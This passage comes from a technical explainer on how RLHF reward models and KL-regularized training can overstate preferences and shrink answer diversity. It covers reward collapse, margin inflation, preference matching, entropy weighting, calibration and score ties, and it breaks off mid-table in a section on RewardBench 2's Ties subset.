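Developers can also prevent the complete fit that collapse requires. Suppose a training set contains many requests for metaphors about time. One labeler picks a river over a glacier, and another, on a slightly different prompt, picks a glacier over a river. Until the network has memorized the individual prompts, it has to score the metaphors similarly on both, and the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is small. Labels about capital cities agree, so the gap between the scores of those answers grows. Disagreement among labels on similar prompts thus partly replaces the repeated votes that most datasets lack. With more passes over the data, the network can memorize each label, and the gap between the metaphors' scores grows too.

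Stopping early requires no extra compute, and many developers already do it for other reasons. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team trained its 72-billion-parameter reward model for a single epoch after finding that longer schedules gave worse results. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on an enterprise language model, describes reward models that memorized their data so heavily that performance collapsed in a second epoch. The developers therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then ran a second stage on about 350,000 better ones. They report only the loss of performance, not what happened to the distribution of scores.

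One epoch is common but not universal. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a test of reward models, notes that several recent projects got strong results with two or more, and it tries one, two and three. When prompts have many ranked answers, the number of epochs can also understate how often the model trains on each answer. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the comparisons together caused overfitting within a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

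*Command A* also departs from strict rankings. In the second stage, some labels reflect how strongly people preferred an answer. Among the highest-quality pairs, ties get a label of 0.5 and clear preferences get 0.999. The optimal margins for these labels under the Bradley-Terry loss are 0 and 6.9. A network that fitted the labels completely would still give different margins to different pairs, so the argument for identical scores would not apply.

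### Do real reward models behave this way?

The theorem also departs from practice by bounding the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers commonly write the Bradley-Terry model with unbounded scores. If scores could range from 0 to 5, the log-sigmoid function would give four ranked answers about 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0, and the tie at the top would disappear. With no limits, strict rankings have no finite optimum, because widening every gap always lowers the loss. Each prompt still presents the same problem, but the scores at any moment depend on how quickly the network has fitted each prompt, and the theorem doesn't imply that these speeds match.

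Recent measurements show that raw scores differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset with six released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores, so a model might score all the answers to one prompt high and all the answers to another low. They accounted for about 0% of the variation in human ratings of the same answers. If the bounded theorem described these models exactly, prompts with the same number of answers would all have the same average score.

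Two prompts can have very different average scores and still have the same gaps between their answers, so different averages do not refute reward collapse in the sense that matters for a policy. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot correct the averages, and shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount does not affect best-of-n or the target distribution. A more direct test would check whether open-ended prompts have smaller gaps than closed ones, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not do.

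They did test whether a reward model can learn prompt-level information if the loss includes it. They trained small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on groups of four rated answers from HelpSteer. All versions of the loss penalized errors in the differences between a prompt's four scores. One version also pulled the average score toward the prompt's average rating, another used average ratings shuffled between prompts, and a third ignored the average. They then pooled answers to 1,123 other prompts and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. At the larger size, the mean rating of the kept answers was 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the loss used the correct averages than when it ignored them.

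The same model was slightly worse at choosing the better of two answers to one prompt, doing so 75.3% of the time compared with 76.1%. So the extra information helps a developer who filters a dataset across many prompts, but this experiment gives no reason to expect better choices between answers to the same prompt. In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, the model with correct averages also selected better answers than a Bradley-Terry model, by 0.180 points.

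A reward model's scores can depend on the prompt even less than they do under reward collapse. A collapsed model may still rank the answers to each prompt correctly and be wrong only about how far apart their scores should be. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found a model whose preferences hardly depended on the prompt. They took pairs of answers from the training data of QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, and replaced each pair's prompt with others from the dataset. Across the replacement prompts, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed centered on its original value.

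Their explanation is that a pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning which answer is generally more appealing, and no training example penalizes it for ignoring the question. To measure this, Mao and colleagues split the gap between two answers into a prompt-free part d, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related remainder. They choose d so that

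average over prompts of σ(gap − d) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to produce those two answers. If the gap is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, and both prompts have equal weight, then the average d is 2 and the remainders are +1 and −1. The remainders average to zero, so they favor neither answer when the prompt is unknown.

They then trained reward models mainly on pairs with a small prompt-free gap in the preferred answer's favor, postponing the others. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 72% under standard training to 82%. To test sensitivity to the prompt more directly, Mao and colleagues took a random half of the pairs in a dataset and added a copy of each with a new instruction to make the answer as short or as long as possible, whichever reversed the preference. A 1-billion-parameter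 model scored 52.0 on RewardBench when trained without these copies. With them, it scored 46.4 under standard training and 51.6 under the new method. The standard model had learned the reversed preferences without tying them closely enough to the instruction.

These results support the view that a reward model can do well on a pairwise loss while making poor use of the prompt. They are not evidence that real models give all prompts the same spread of scores, which is a separate fault and needs a different remedy. Selecting pairs by their prompt-free gap encourages the model to use the prompt, but it does not set how far apart two good metaphors should score. To check for collapse, a developer can take held-out prompts of both kinds, subtract each prompt's average score, and compare the spread that remains after each epoch.

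### From identical scores to similar answers

Song and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is a conjecture that reward collapse makes outputs less varied. The conjecture is easiest to defend for single pairs. If one labeler preferred the thief metaphor to the glacier metaphor, a fully fitted model with scores between 0 and 1 scores the thief a full point higher, the same gap as between Wellington and Auckland. If the reference model finds the two metaphors equally likely and β = 0.1, the target distribution makes the thief about 22,000 times as probable as the glacier. A ratio that large may be harmless when it suppresses a wrong capital, but here it almost eliminates a good metaphor.

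With longer rankings, the prompt-aware remedy could reduce variety. Suppose an open-ended prompt has four answers that are equally likely under the reference model, and β is again 0.1. The collapsed log-sigmoid scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 give the top two answers 50% each, while the more evenly spaced scores from U(z) = −1/z give 96% to the top answer and 4% to the next. The size of the effect depends on β. At β = 0.25, the weaker answers regain some probability, and the scores from log z and log-sigmoid both leave about 2.2 effective answers (the exponential of the entropy). A continuous range of scores may describe the quality of short stories better, but several stories keep substantial probability in the target distribution only if the top scores are close together.

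The same scores can also affect training differently on different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) links the size of the training signal to reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's current answers to a prompt. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the policy is already right 95% of the time, the variance is 0.0475. If two metaphors written for an open-ended prompt also score 1 and 0, and the policy gives each half the time, the variance is 0.25. The same scores therefore have more influence on the open-ended prompt, where training can still reduce variety. Rescaling scores within a group of samples changes this comparison.

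Kim and Seo trained policies with a reward that depends on the type of query, citing an earlier distinction between open-ended and closed-ended prompts. They built the reward by hand instead of learning it from rankings. For open-ended queries, they multiplied an answer's length by its share of non-repeated three-word sequences and by its relevance to the query. For closed-ended queries, they replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer. To keep training stable, they rescaled that similarity to the same range as the length score, so both types of query shared a range even though different qualities earned a high score.

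Kim and Seo trained LLaMA-2-7B with PPO on each version of the reward and scored the results with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for human judgment. When length alone was the reward, the larger model's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. When the reward depended on query type, the score rose more slowly at first but most consistently. This is some evidence that treating the two types of query differently makes a reward safer to optimize. Kim and Seo measured the quality of the answers and how closely they kept to the query, but not how much answers to the same query differed.

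## Keeping reward margins from overstating preferences

A reward model can predict people's choices perfectly and still produce a policy that nearly always gives the same answer. Training with a KL penalty divides each reward margin by β, which is usually well below 1, so a small margin can become a large difference in probability. Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for the ratio of two answers' target probabilities shows how:

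log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (R(a) − R(b)) / β

The first term on the right comes from the reference model, and the second is the reward margin divided by β.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the thief metaphor to the glacier, and the reference model finds the two equally likely. The correct Bradley-Terry margin is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If these are the only two answers, the target probability of the thief is 60% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the second term is 0.405/0.1 = 4.05, so the odds are 58 to 1 and the probability rises to 98%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement.

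| Share of people who prefer A | Correct margin | A's target at β = 1 | A's target at β = 0.1 | A's target at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% | above 99.9999% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They argue that the same effect removes harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms. By the table's figures, a 51% preference for one synonym almost eliminates the other at β = 0.01 but leaves it in regular use at β = 0.1. In a more extreme case from GX-Chen and colleagues, β is 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, and a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry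 model, a difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer the first answer.

These figures assume that scores are in log odds, the scale used in the Bradley-Terry loss. If a developer halves every score before training the policy, β = 0.1 has the effect of β = 0.2. Values of β from different projects are therefore comparable only if the projects' scores are on the same scale.

### Why one label per pair inflates the margin

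In the example above, the reward model had learned the 60% preference exactly, with a margin of 0.405. With only one label per pair, the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows past 0.405. It is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.049 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, and it never reaches a minimum. Many votes on the pair would limit the margin, because the 40% who chose the glacier would add a loss that rises with the margin.

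*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) cites a 1957 condition for when finite Bradley-Terry scores exist. When each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, the best-fitting scores are finite only if a path of arrows leads from every answer to every other. A pair with a single label has one arrow and no path back, so its best-fitting scores are not finite.

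*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic. If everyone prefers one answer, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward margin. Dividing that margin by any KL coefficient β leaves it infinite, so the target policy gives the other answer zero probability, however strong the penalty. Azar et al. also conclude that small samples make preferences look deterministic when they aren't. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one labeler the data always look unanimous.

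Azar and colleagues also object to using log odds as the reward. Raising an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 60% adds 0.405 to its reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.3%. Few users would notice the second improvement, but the policy gains the same reward from both.

They tested the argument on a toy problem with three possible answers and one consistent comparison for each pair. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model and in theory has the same optimum as RLHF. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every penalty strength they tried.

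Ordinary RLHF has some protection that DPO lacks. Azar and colleagues point out that reward models in practice underfit their labels, so the margins stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. But this protection comes from incomplete training, so it shrinks as the reward model fits its data more closely. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists predicted probabilities that drift toward 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models.

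### Preference collapse and preference matching

The reference model can distort the result even when the margins are right. Suppose 60% of people prefer the glacier to the thief, but the reference model makes the thief nine times as likely. At β = 1, the log-ratio of thief to glacier is 2.20 − 0.405 = 1.79, so the thief gets 86% of the outputs. At β = 0.1, the margin outweighs the reference model, and the glacier gets 86%. A β of about 0.16 would give the glacier exactly 60%, but another pair of answers would need a different value.

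Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this problem preference collapse: the policy gives almost all its probability to one answer and practically ignores the people who prefer another. They stress that it can happen with a perfect reward model. As an alternative they define preference matching, in which each answer's probability is

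π(y) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′))

The sum is over all possible answers. This policy produces the thief and the glacier in proportion to how often people prefer each.

To find a penalty that leads to this policy, Xiao and colleagues write the objective as the average of R(y) + g(π(y)) and solve for the function g. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so R + g(π) + π · g′(π) has to be the same for every answer. Preference matching requires R to equal log π plus a constant. Together these conditions give

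g(π) + π · g′(π) = −log π + constant

The solution is g(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the policy's answers is the policy's entropy. The objective should therefore add the entropy to the reward with a weight of 1, and leave out the reference model.

Leaving out the reference model causes trouble because nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model has never learned to score them. When Xiao and colleagues applied the version without it to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step.) One answer from a Llama-2-7B model trained this way was just the word "thank" repeated. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only where the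 reference model's probability exceeds a threshold and keeps the usual KL penalty elsewhere.

They trained both models on the HH-RLHF data and measured how far each policy's relative probabilities for pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence was 2.23 under standard RLHF and 1.57 under the conditional method. The best result for OPT-1.3B was at β = 0.1, where the divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The conditional method had the lower divergence in all 18 combinations of model, β and threshold.

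It also had lower entropy in all 18. In the Llama-2-7B comparison just described, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. A policy that matched the reward model's preferences more closely did not give more varied answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on tokens or answers that were already likely under the reference model.

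The difficulty arises partly because the method compares individual texts, whereas people's preferences usually concern ideas. Xiao and colleagues found that for most random pairs, the reference model gave nearly all the probability to one of the two answers, and they suspect length is the reason. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a 30-token answer is roughly 1,000 times less likely than a 20-token one. The reference model may still express the longer answer's idea often, since there are many more ways to word it at that length.

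### Controlling entropy separately

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but give entropy its own weight. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The standard objective multiplies both by β. Slocum and colleagues use a separate weight for the entropy, written η here, and the log-ratio becomes

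log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = (β/η) · log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (R(a) − R(b)) / η

Setting η = β restores the standard objective. With β = 0.1, the thief from the 60% example gets 98% at η = 0.1, 88% at η = 0.2, and 60% at η = 1. A larger η also shrinks the reference model's contribution, so at β = 0.1 and η = 0.2, a 6-to-1 ratio under the reference model counts as about 2.4 to 1. Raising β alone would shrink the effect of the margin but leave the 6-to-1 ratio unchanged.

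The ratio η/β works like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens the distribution over each token, so unlikely tokens accumulate and long texts become incoherent. Flattening the distribution over complete answers preserves their ranking by probability.

Slocum and colleagues built the two weights into DPO, so they did not train a separate reward model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared three measures of quality with three of per-prompt diversity, which gave nine trade-off curves. Their method beat DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine curves, and it beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens on six. Quality still fell as η rose, and the best results came from values of η between β and 1, short of full proportional representation.

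They also tested whether variety helps with mathematics, where a model can make many attempts at a problem. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best. On the hardest problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their method solved 10% more problems than standard DPO within 128 attempts and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result.

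On two multiple-choice tests, standard DPO made the model's confidence less reliable than it was before preference training. Slocum and colleagues' method made it more reliable than before training, with similar accuracy.

### Limiting margins while the reward model trains

A developer can keep the reward model from learning extreme margins instead of changing the policy's objective. Label smoothing does this by treating each label as slightly uncertain. If the training target is a 95% chance of the chosen answer instead of 100%, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. This method needs no extra computation, but it sets the same limit for every pair. A correct answer about a capital city and a slightly preferred metaphor can both end up 2.94 ahead of the alternative, and at β = 0.1 that margin makes the higher-scoring answer about six trillion times as likely. The labels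 of 0.999 in *Command A* limit the policy even less.

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* proposes adding invented comparisons to the data. If every pair starts with half a win for each answer, one real label makes the tally 1.5 to 0.5, and the best-fitting margin is 1.10. Ten unanimous labels give a margin of 3.04, and a 6–4 vote gives 0.37. Unlike label smoothing, this method lets the margin grow as more labels agree. With one label per pair, though, it gives every pair the same limit, as label smoothing does.

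Another option is to penalize large scores or margins directly. Adding 0.05 · m² to the loss stops the margin for a single label at 1.6, but it also shrinks margins that were right, giving a well-measured 60% preference a margin of 0.29 instead of 0.405. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* uses a penalty that is weak at moderate confidence and grows as the predicted probability approaches 1. It pushes against a wider margin about ten times more strongly at 99.9% than at 99%. The paper proves that the resulting optimum is finite.

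These penalties differ from a margin loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the remedies for the Bradley-Terry model's limitations. A margin loss requires the chosen answer to lead by a minimum gap. This can help a reward model separate good answers from bad ones, but it makes overstated preferences worse. With a required gap of 1, a 60–40 split in the labels produces a margin of 0.73, and at β = 0.1 the favored answer gets 99.9% instead of 98%. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that the margin should adapt because a reward model needs to learn the distance between two answers as well as their order.

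### Calibrating and transforming finished scores

Temperature calibration corrects overconfidence after training. The developer sets aside some labeled pairs, divides all the scores by a number T, and chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on those pairs. If the model gives its preferred answers a 90% chance of being chosen, but labelers choose them only 75% of the time, its margins are twice as wide as they should be, and T = 2 corrects them. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the answers, so best-of-n still selects the same ones.

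One value of T can't correct a model that is overconfident about metaphors but accurate about capitals. Dividing the scores by T also has the same effect on the target distribution as multiplying β by T, so a developer who later retunes β may undo the correction. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that β itself can help calibrate an imperfect reward model. Separate temperatures for open-ended and closed prompts would change the relative sizes of the margins, which no single β can do. Even if calibration makes the margins accurate, a 60% preference still becomes 98% at β = 0.1.

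*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning as a probability, because only the differences between scores matter. This is true even when margins are calibrated, so a developer has to compare a score with another one to interpret it.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each score with that of a reference answer to the same prompt. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference answer, and use the logarithm of that probability as the new reward:

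u(y) = log σ(R(y) − R(reference answer))

This reward is never above zero, so an answer that already reliably beats the reference answer has little left to gain. In the paper's example, one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw scores make the second answer 10 times as likely as the first, while the transformed scores make it 1.01 times as likely. At β = 0.1, these ratios are about 11 billion and 1.09.

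The effect depends on how the answers compare with the reference answer. The next table shows the transformation applied to the 60% example, again at β = 0.1.

| Position of the less preferred answer | Target for the preferred answer, raw scores | Target, transformed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points below the reference answer | 98% | 98% |
| Level with it | 98% | 86% |
| 3 points above it | 98% | 54% |

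The transformation therefore protects variety among good answers and still suppresses weak ones. But a high reference score limits this protection. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, so most of those answers fall below it and keep much of their original margins. A lower reference would protect more answers, including some mediocre ones.

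Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on either the raw or the transformed scores. With two larger models as judges, the policies trained on transformed scores had higher win rates over the starting model at every level of KL divergence. They also produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. When trained for harmlessness on the raw scores, the policy began to give similar answers to different questions, many of which advised the user to see a therapist, doctor or other professional. The transformation made this advice much less common, which suggests that it increased across-prompt diversity. Wang and colleagues did not measure per-prompt diversity.

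The method requires an estimate of the reference score for every prompt. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained two more models to predict the mean and spread of the scores. When they instead used zero as the reference score for every prompt, the policy did worse than with raw scores, because the level of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference.

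Azar and colleagues propose a different bounded reward, an answer's average chance of beating another sampled answer. If the thief and the glacier are equally likely opponents and an answer compared with itself gets half a win, the thief's win rate in the 60% example is 0.55 and the glacier's is 0.45. At β = 0.1, this margin of 0.10 gives the thief a target of 73%. A unanimous preference gives win rates of 0.75 and 0.25 and a target of 99.3%. But at β = 1, even a unanimously preferred answer has a target of only 62%, so this reward needs a small β to remove bad answers. They tested it only on toy problems with three or four answers, using a direct method like DPO.

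Clipping is a simpler method, in which the developer chooses a floor and a ceiling and moves any score outside them to the nearer limit. No margin can then exceed the distance between the two limits. A distance of 1 still allows a ratio of about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. To keep the ratio below 9 to 1, the distance would have to be 0.22, and then a 56% preference could get the same margin as a unanimous one. Answers beyond the same limit also become tied, so best-of-n can no longer choose between them. Raw scores differ widely between prompts, so unless the developer centers them first, fixed limits could give all the answers to one prompt the same score while leaving the scores for another prompt unchanged.

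Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how well alignment methods serve users who disagree. A method's distortion is the factor by which its policy's average benefit to users falls short of the best possible. They show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices respond to differences in benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces this growth to a mismatch between the distribution of answers people compared and the distribution of answers the reference model gives. When the two match, RLHF with clipped rewards comes within a constant factor of the lowest distortion any method can achieve. A developer can reduce the mismatch by having people compare the reference model's own answers.

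### When favoring the majority is the aim

A policy can have low distortion and still give everyone the same metaphor, because the average benefit can be high if most people like it. For many purposes that is reasonable. If 60% of users prefer the thief metaphor and each user sees one answer, a policy that always gives the thief shows 60% of users their favorite. A policy that chooses at random in a 60–40 split does so for only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Proportional answers do better when users ask for several suggestions, or when it matters that thousands of people don't all get the same answer.

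The case for concentrating probability on the preferred answer is stronger when a question has a correct answer. If 80% of labelers pick the right capital, a policy that matched their choices would be wrong a fifth of the time, while the target at β = 0.1 would be wrong about once in a million answers. Xiao and colleagues therefore want preference matching only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste.

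Label noise is another reason. Slocum and colleagues report that labelers disagree on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If so, sharpening the preferences works like a majority vote, which may be why quality fell at their highest settings of η.

A majority vote removes errors only if the reward model has identified the majority. When 60% of people prefer the thief, a single label favors the glacier 40% of the time, and a reward model that memorizes that label will score the glacier much higher than the thief. A small β then concentrates the policy on the minority's choice. Developers who want the majority answer therefore also need to avoid overfitting, either by collecting more votes per pair or by stopping training before the network memorizes individual labels.

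## Handling answers that are almost equally good

If people like several metaphors equally, any differences between their reward scores are errors. Training still favors the higher-scoring metaphors, just as it would if the scores reflected a real preference, such as 60% of people preferring one metaphor to another.

### Exact ties keep rare answers rare

Two answers with exactly the same score keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model at any β, so a rare good answer stays rare. Suppose the reference model gives a river metaphor a probability of 0.60, a candle metaphor 0.01, and various weak answers the other 0.39. The river and the candle both score 2, and the weak answers score 0. The target distribution gives the candle 1.5% at β = 1 and 1.6% at β = 0.1. Lowering β removes the weak answers, but the river stays 60 times as likely as the candle. GX-Chen and colleagues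 show that using the KL divergence in the other direction for the penalty would not make the candle more likely relative to the river.

The candle would have to score β · log 60 higher than the river to become equally likely. That gap is 4.1 at β = 1, 0.41 at β = 0.1 and 0.04 at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good answers that scored 0.75 and 1.0. The higher-scoring answer was less likely under the reference model. According to the formula, the policy would switch to that answer once β fell below 0.13, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

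Exact ties are uncommon because a reward model outputs a decimal number, and even two wordings of the same idea usually get different scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database page with results for 188 models on one reward-model test, marks about 2% of the results as ties.

### Near ties let scoring errors choose

Suppose ten metaphors are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model's scores contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the target distribution when the ten errors are spaced as ten such draws would be on average.

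| β | Share of the top-scoring metaphor | Effective number of metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 1.03 |

At β = 0.01, one metaphor gets almost all the probability, although it is no better than the other nine. Reward errors of 0.1 are hard to avoid, since telling a margin that small (a 52.5% preference) apart from an even split would take more than 1,500 judgments of the same pair.

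When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the lower-scoring one has less than 1% of the other's target probability if it scores more than 4.6 · β lower. At β = 0.01, that gap is only 0.046, less than half the standard deviation of the errors. If there were a thousand equally good metaphors instead of ten, about three would score within 0.046 of the highest score.

These errors don't average out across users, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. The metaphor that happens to score highest therefore wins for everyone who sends the prompt. Best-of-n has the same weakness, with no β to limit it, because it picks the top-scoring draw whether the lead is 0.001 or 10. With ten equally likely metaphors and 16 draws, the top-scoring metaphor is drawn at least once, and therefore chosen, 81% of the time.

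More preference data helps a reward model rank answers that are close in quality but not equal. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares learning from a set of true scores with learning from evenly spaced scores in the same order. The evenly spaced scores were much easier to learn from small samples, because a moderate error rarely reverses two answers that are far apart. This advantage shrank with more data. But if two answers are equally good, there is no correct order to learn, and extra data can only shrink the spurious gap between their learned scores. Random error typically falls with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 would take about a hundred times as many labels.

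### Sampling can break an exact tie

Training can make one answer more likely than another even when the reward model scores them identically. For example, a simple policy might have one adjustable weight per answer, where a higher weight means a higher probability. It gives the river answer a probability of 45%, the glacier answer 45% and a weak answer 10%. The river and glacier answers each score 1, and the weak one scores 0. If a group of four samples contains two river answers, one glacier answer and one weak answer, the average score is 0.75. Each sample's advantage is its score minus that average, so each good sample has an advantage of 0.25 and the weak one has −0.75.

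With a step size of 1, the update adds each sample's advantage to the weight of the sampled answer. The river gains 0.50 because it appeared twice, and the glacier gains 0.25. The river is now 1.28 times as likely as the glacier.

Another group could have favored the glacier, but an imbalance tends to grow once it exists. If the policy gives the river 60% and the glacier 10%, the river is sampled six times as often, and its weight rises six times as fast on average. Rare answers fare worst. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight, and each time it is missing, the good answers that did appear become more likely relative to it.

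Once the policy stops producing the weak answer, every sample has the same score and every advantage is zero, so the policy keeps whatever split it has reached. A KL penalty, if developers use one, pulls the split back toward the reference model's ratio, but only weakly when β is small. A real language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so its training will follow this pattern less neatly. The example still shows how a policy can end up narrower than its target even when the reward model's scores are correct.

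### Scores and human ratings of similar answers

Researchers need prompts with several good answers, and enough raters to tell a tie from a disagreement, to test whether reward models treat equally good answers equally. Jiang and colleagues provide both in the dataset for their study of 26,000 open-ended queries. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each item. Of these, 18,750 were ratings of single answers from 1 to 5, covering 15 answers to each of 50 prompts. The other 12,500 were comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

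They then scored the same answers with six reward models and with two language models, GPT-4o and Prometheus, as judges under two sets of instructions. For each of the 500 pairs, they compared the difference between the model's two scores with the preference people expressed. They repeated this on smaller sets of the pairs that the most annotators had called similar in quality. The table shows the correlations.

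| Model | All 500 pairs | 400 most similar | 300 most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
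| GPT-4o as judge, helpful, honest and harmless | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly calibrated for answers of similar quality. Correlations also fell on the pairs that divided annotators most. But part of the decline is unavoidable, because human judgments vary less when only similar pairs are kept, and that would lower even a good reward model's correlation. With 300 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so the small declines for Nemotron and GPT-4o could be due to chance.

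The low correlations on the full set are harder to explain away. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the answers by the probability that 56 ordinary language models assigned to them. The correlations for these rankings ran from 0.31 to 0.46 on all the pairs, higher than for five of the six reward models. People seem to have tended to prefer the more probable answer, which fits the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe.

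Correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards, which matters most for training. If a reward model gave two equally good answers 2.000 and 2.001, it would have no useful correlation on such pairs, but it would do almost no harm at β = 0.1. If it gave them 2 and 4 in a random order, the correlation would be the same, but training would nearly eliminate one of the answers.

The same study is better known for finding that different models give similar answers to the same query, with average embedding similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models even wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. These results don't show that reward models cause the similarity, because Jiang and colleagues did no causal analysis. They list pretraining data, alignment, memorization and contamination among the possible explanations.

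### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* directly tests the size of the gaps between answers' scores. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts, which people wrote with some help from AI models. Each prompt has several correct answers and many incorrect ones. For example, one prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" should get about the same score, and both should score higher than "brown".

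The score for the subset combines an accuracy test and a margin test. The accuracy test checks that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect answer. The margin test checks that the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers red, green and violet 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, and the incorrect answer brown 1.5. It passes the accuracy test but fails the margin test, because red and violet are 3.0 apart while violet and brown are only 0.5 apart. A model that gave the same answers 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 1.0 would pass both.

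Scores on Ties varied widely in the 2025 paper. LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B, a language model that works as a judge, scored highest, with 90.6 out of 100. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average over the whole benchmark but scored 81.2 on Ties, and two smaller models from the same family, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, scored about 67.5. Newer Ties results are harder to find, partly because some later work leaves the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops the prompts because they don't fit its evaluation format.

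The *RewardBench 2* team also trained its own reward models, which gives some idea of what affects the score. These are the Ties scores of its best models for several starting points, all trained on the same two preference datasets combined:

| Starting model | Ties score |
|---|---|
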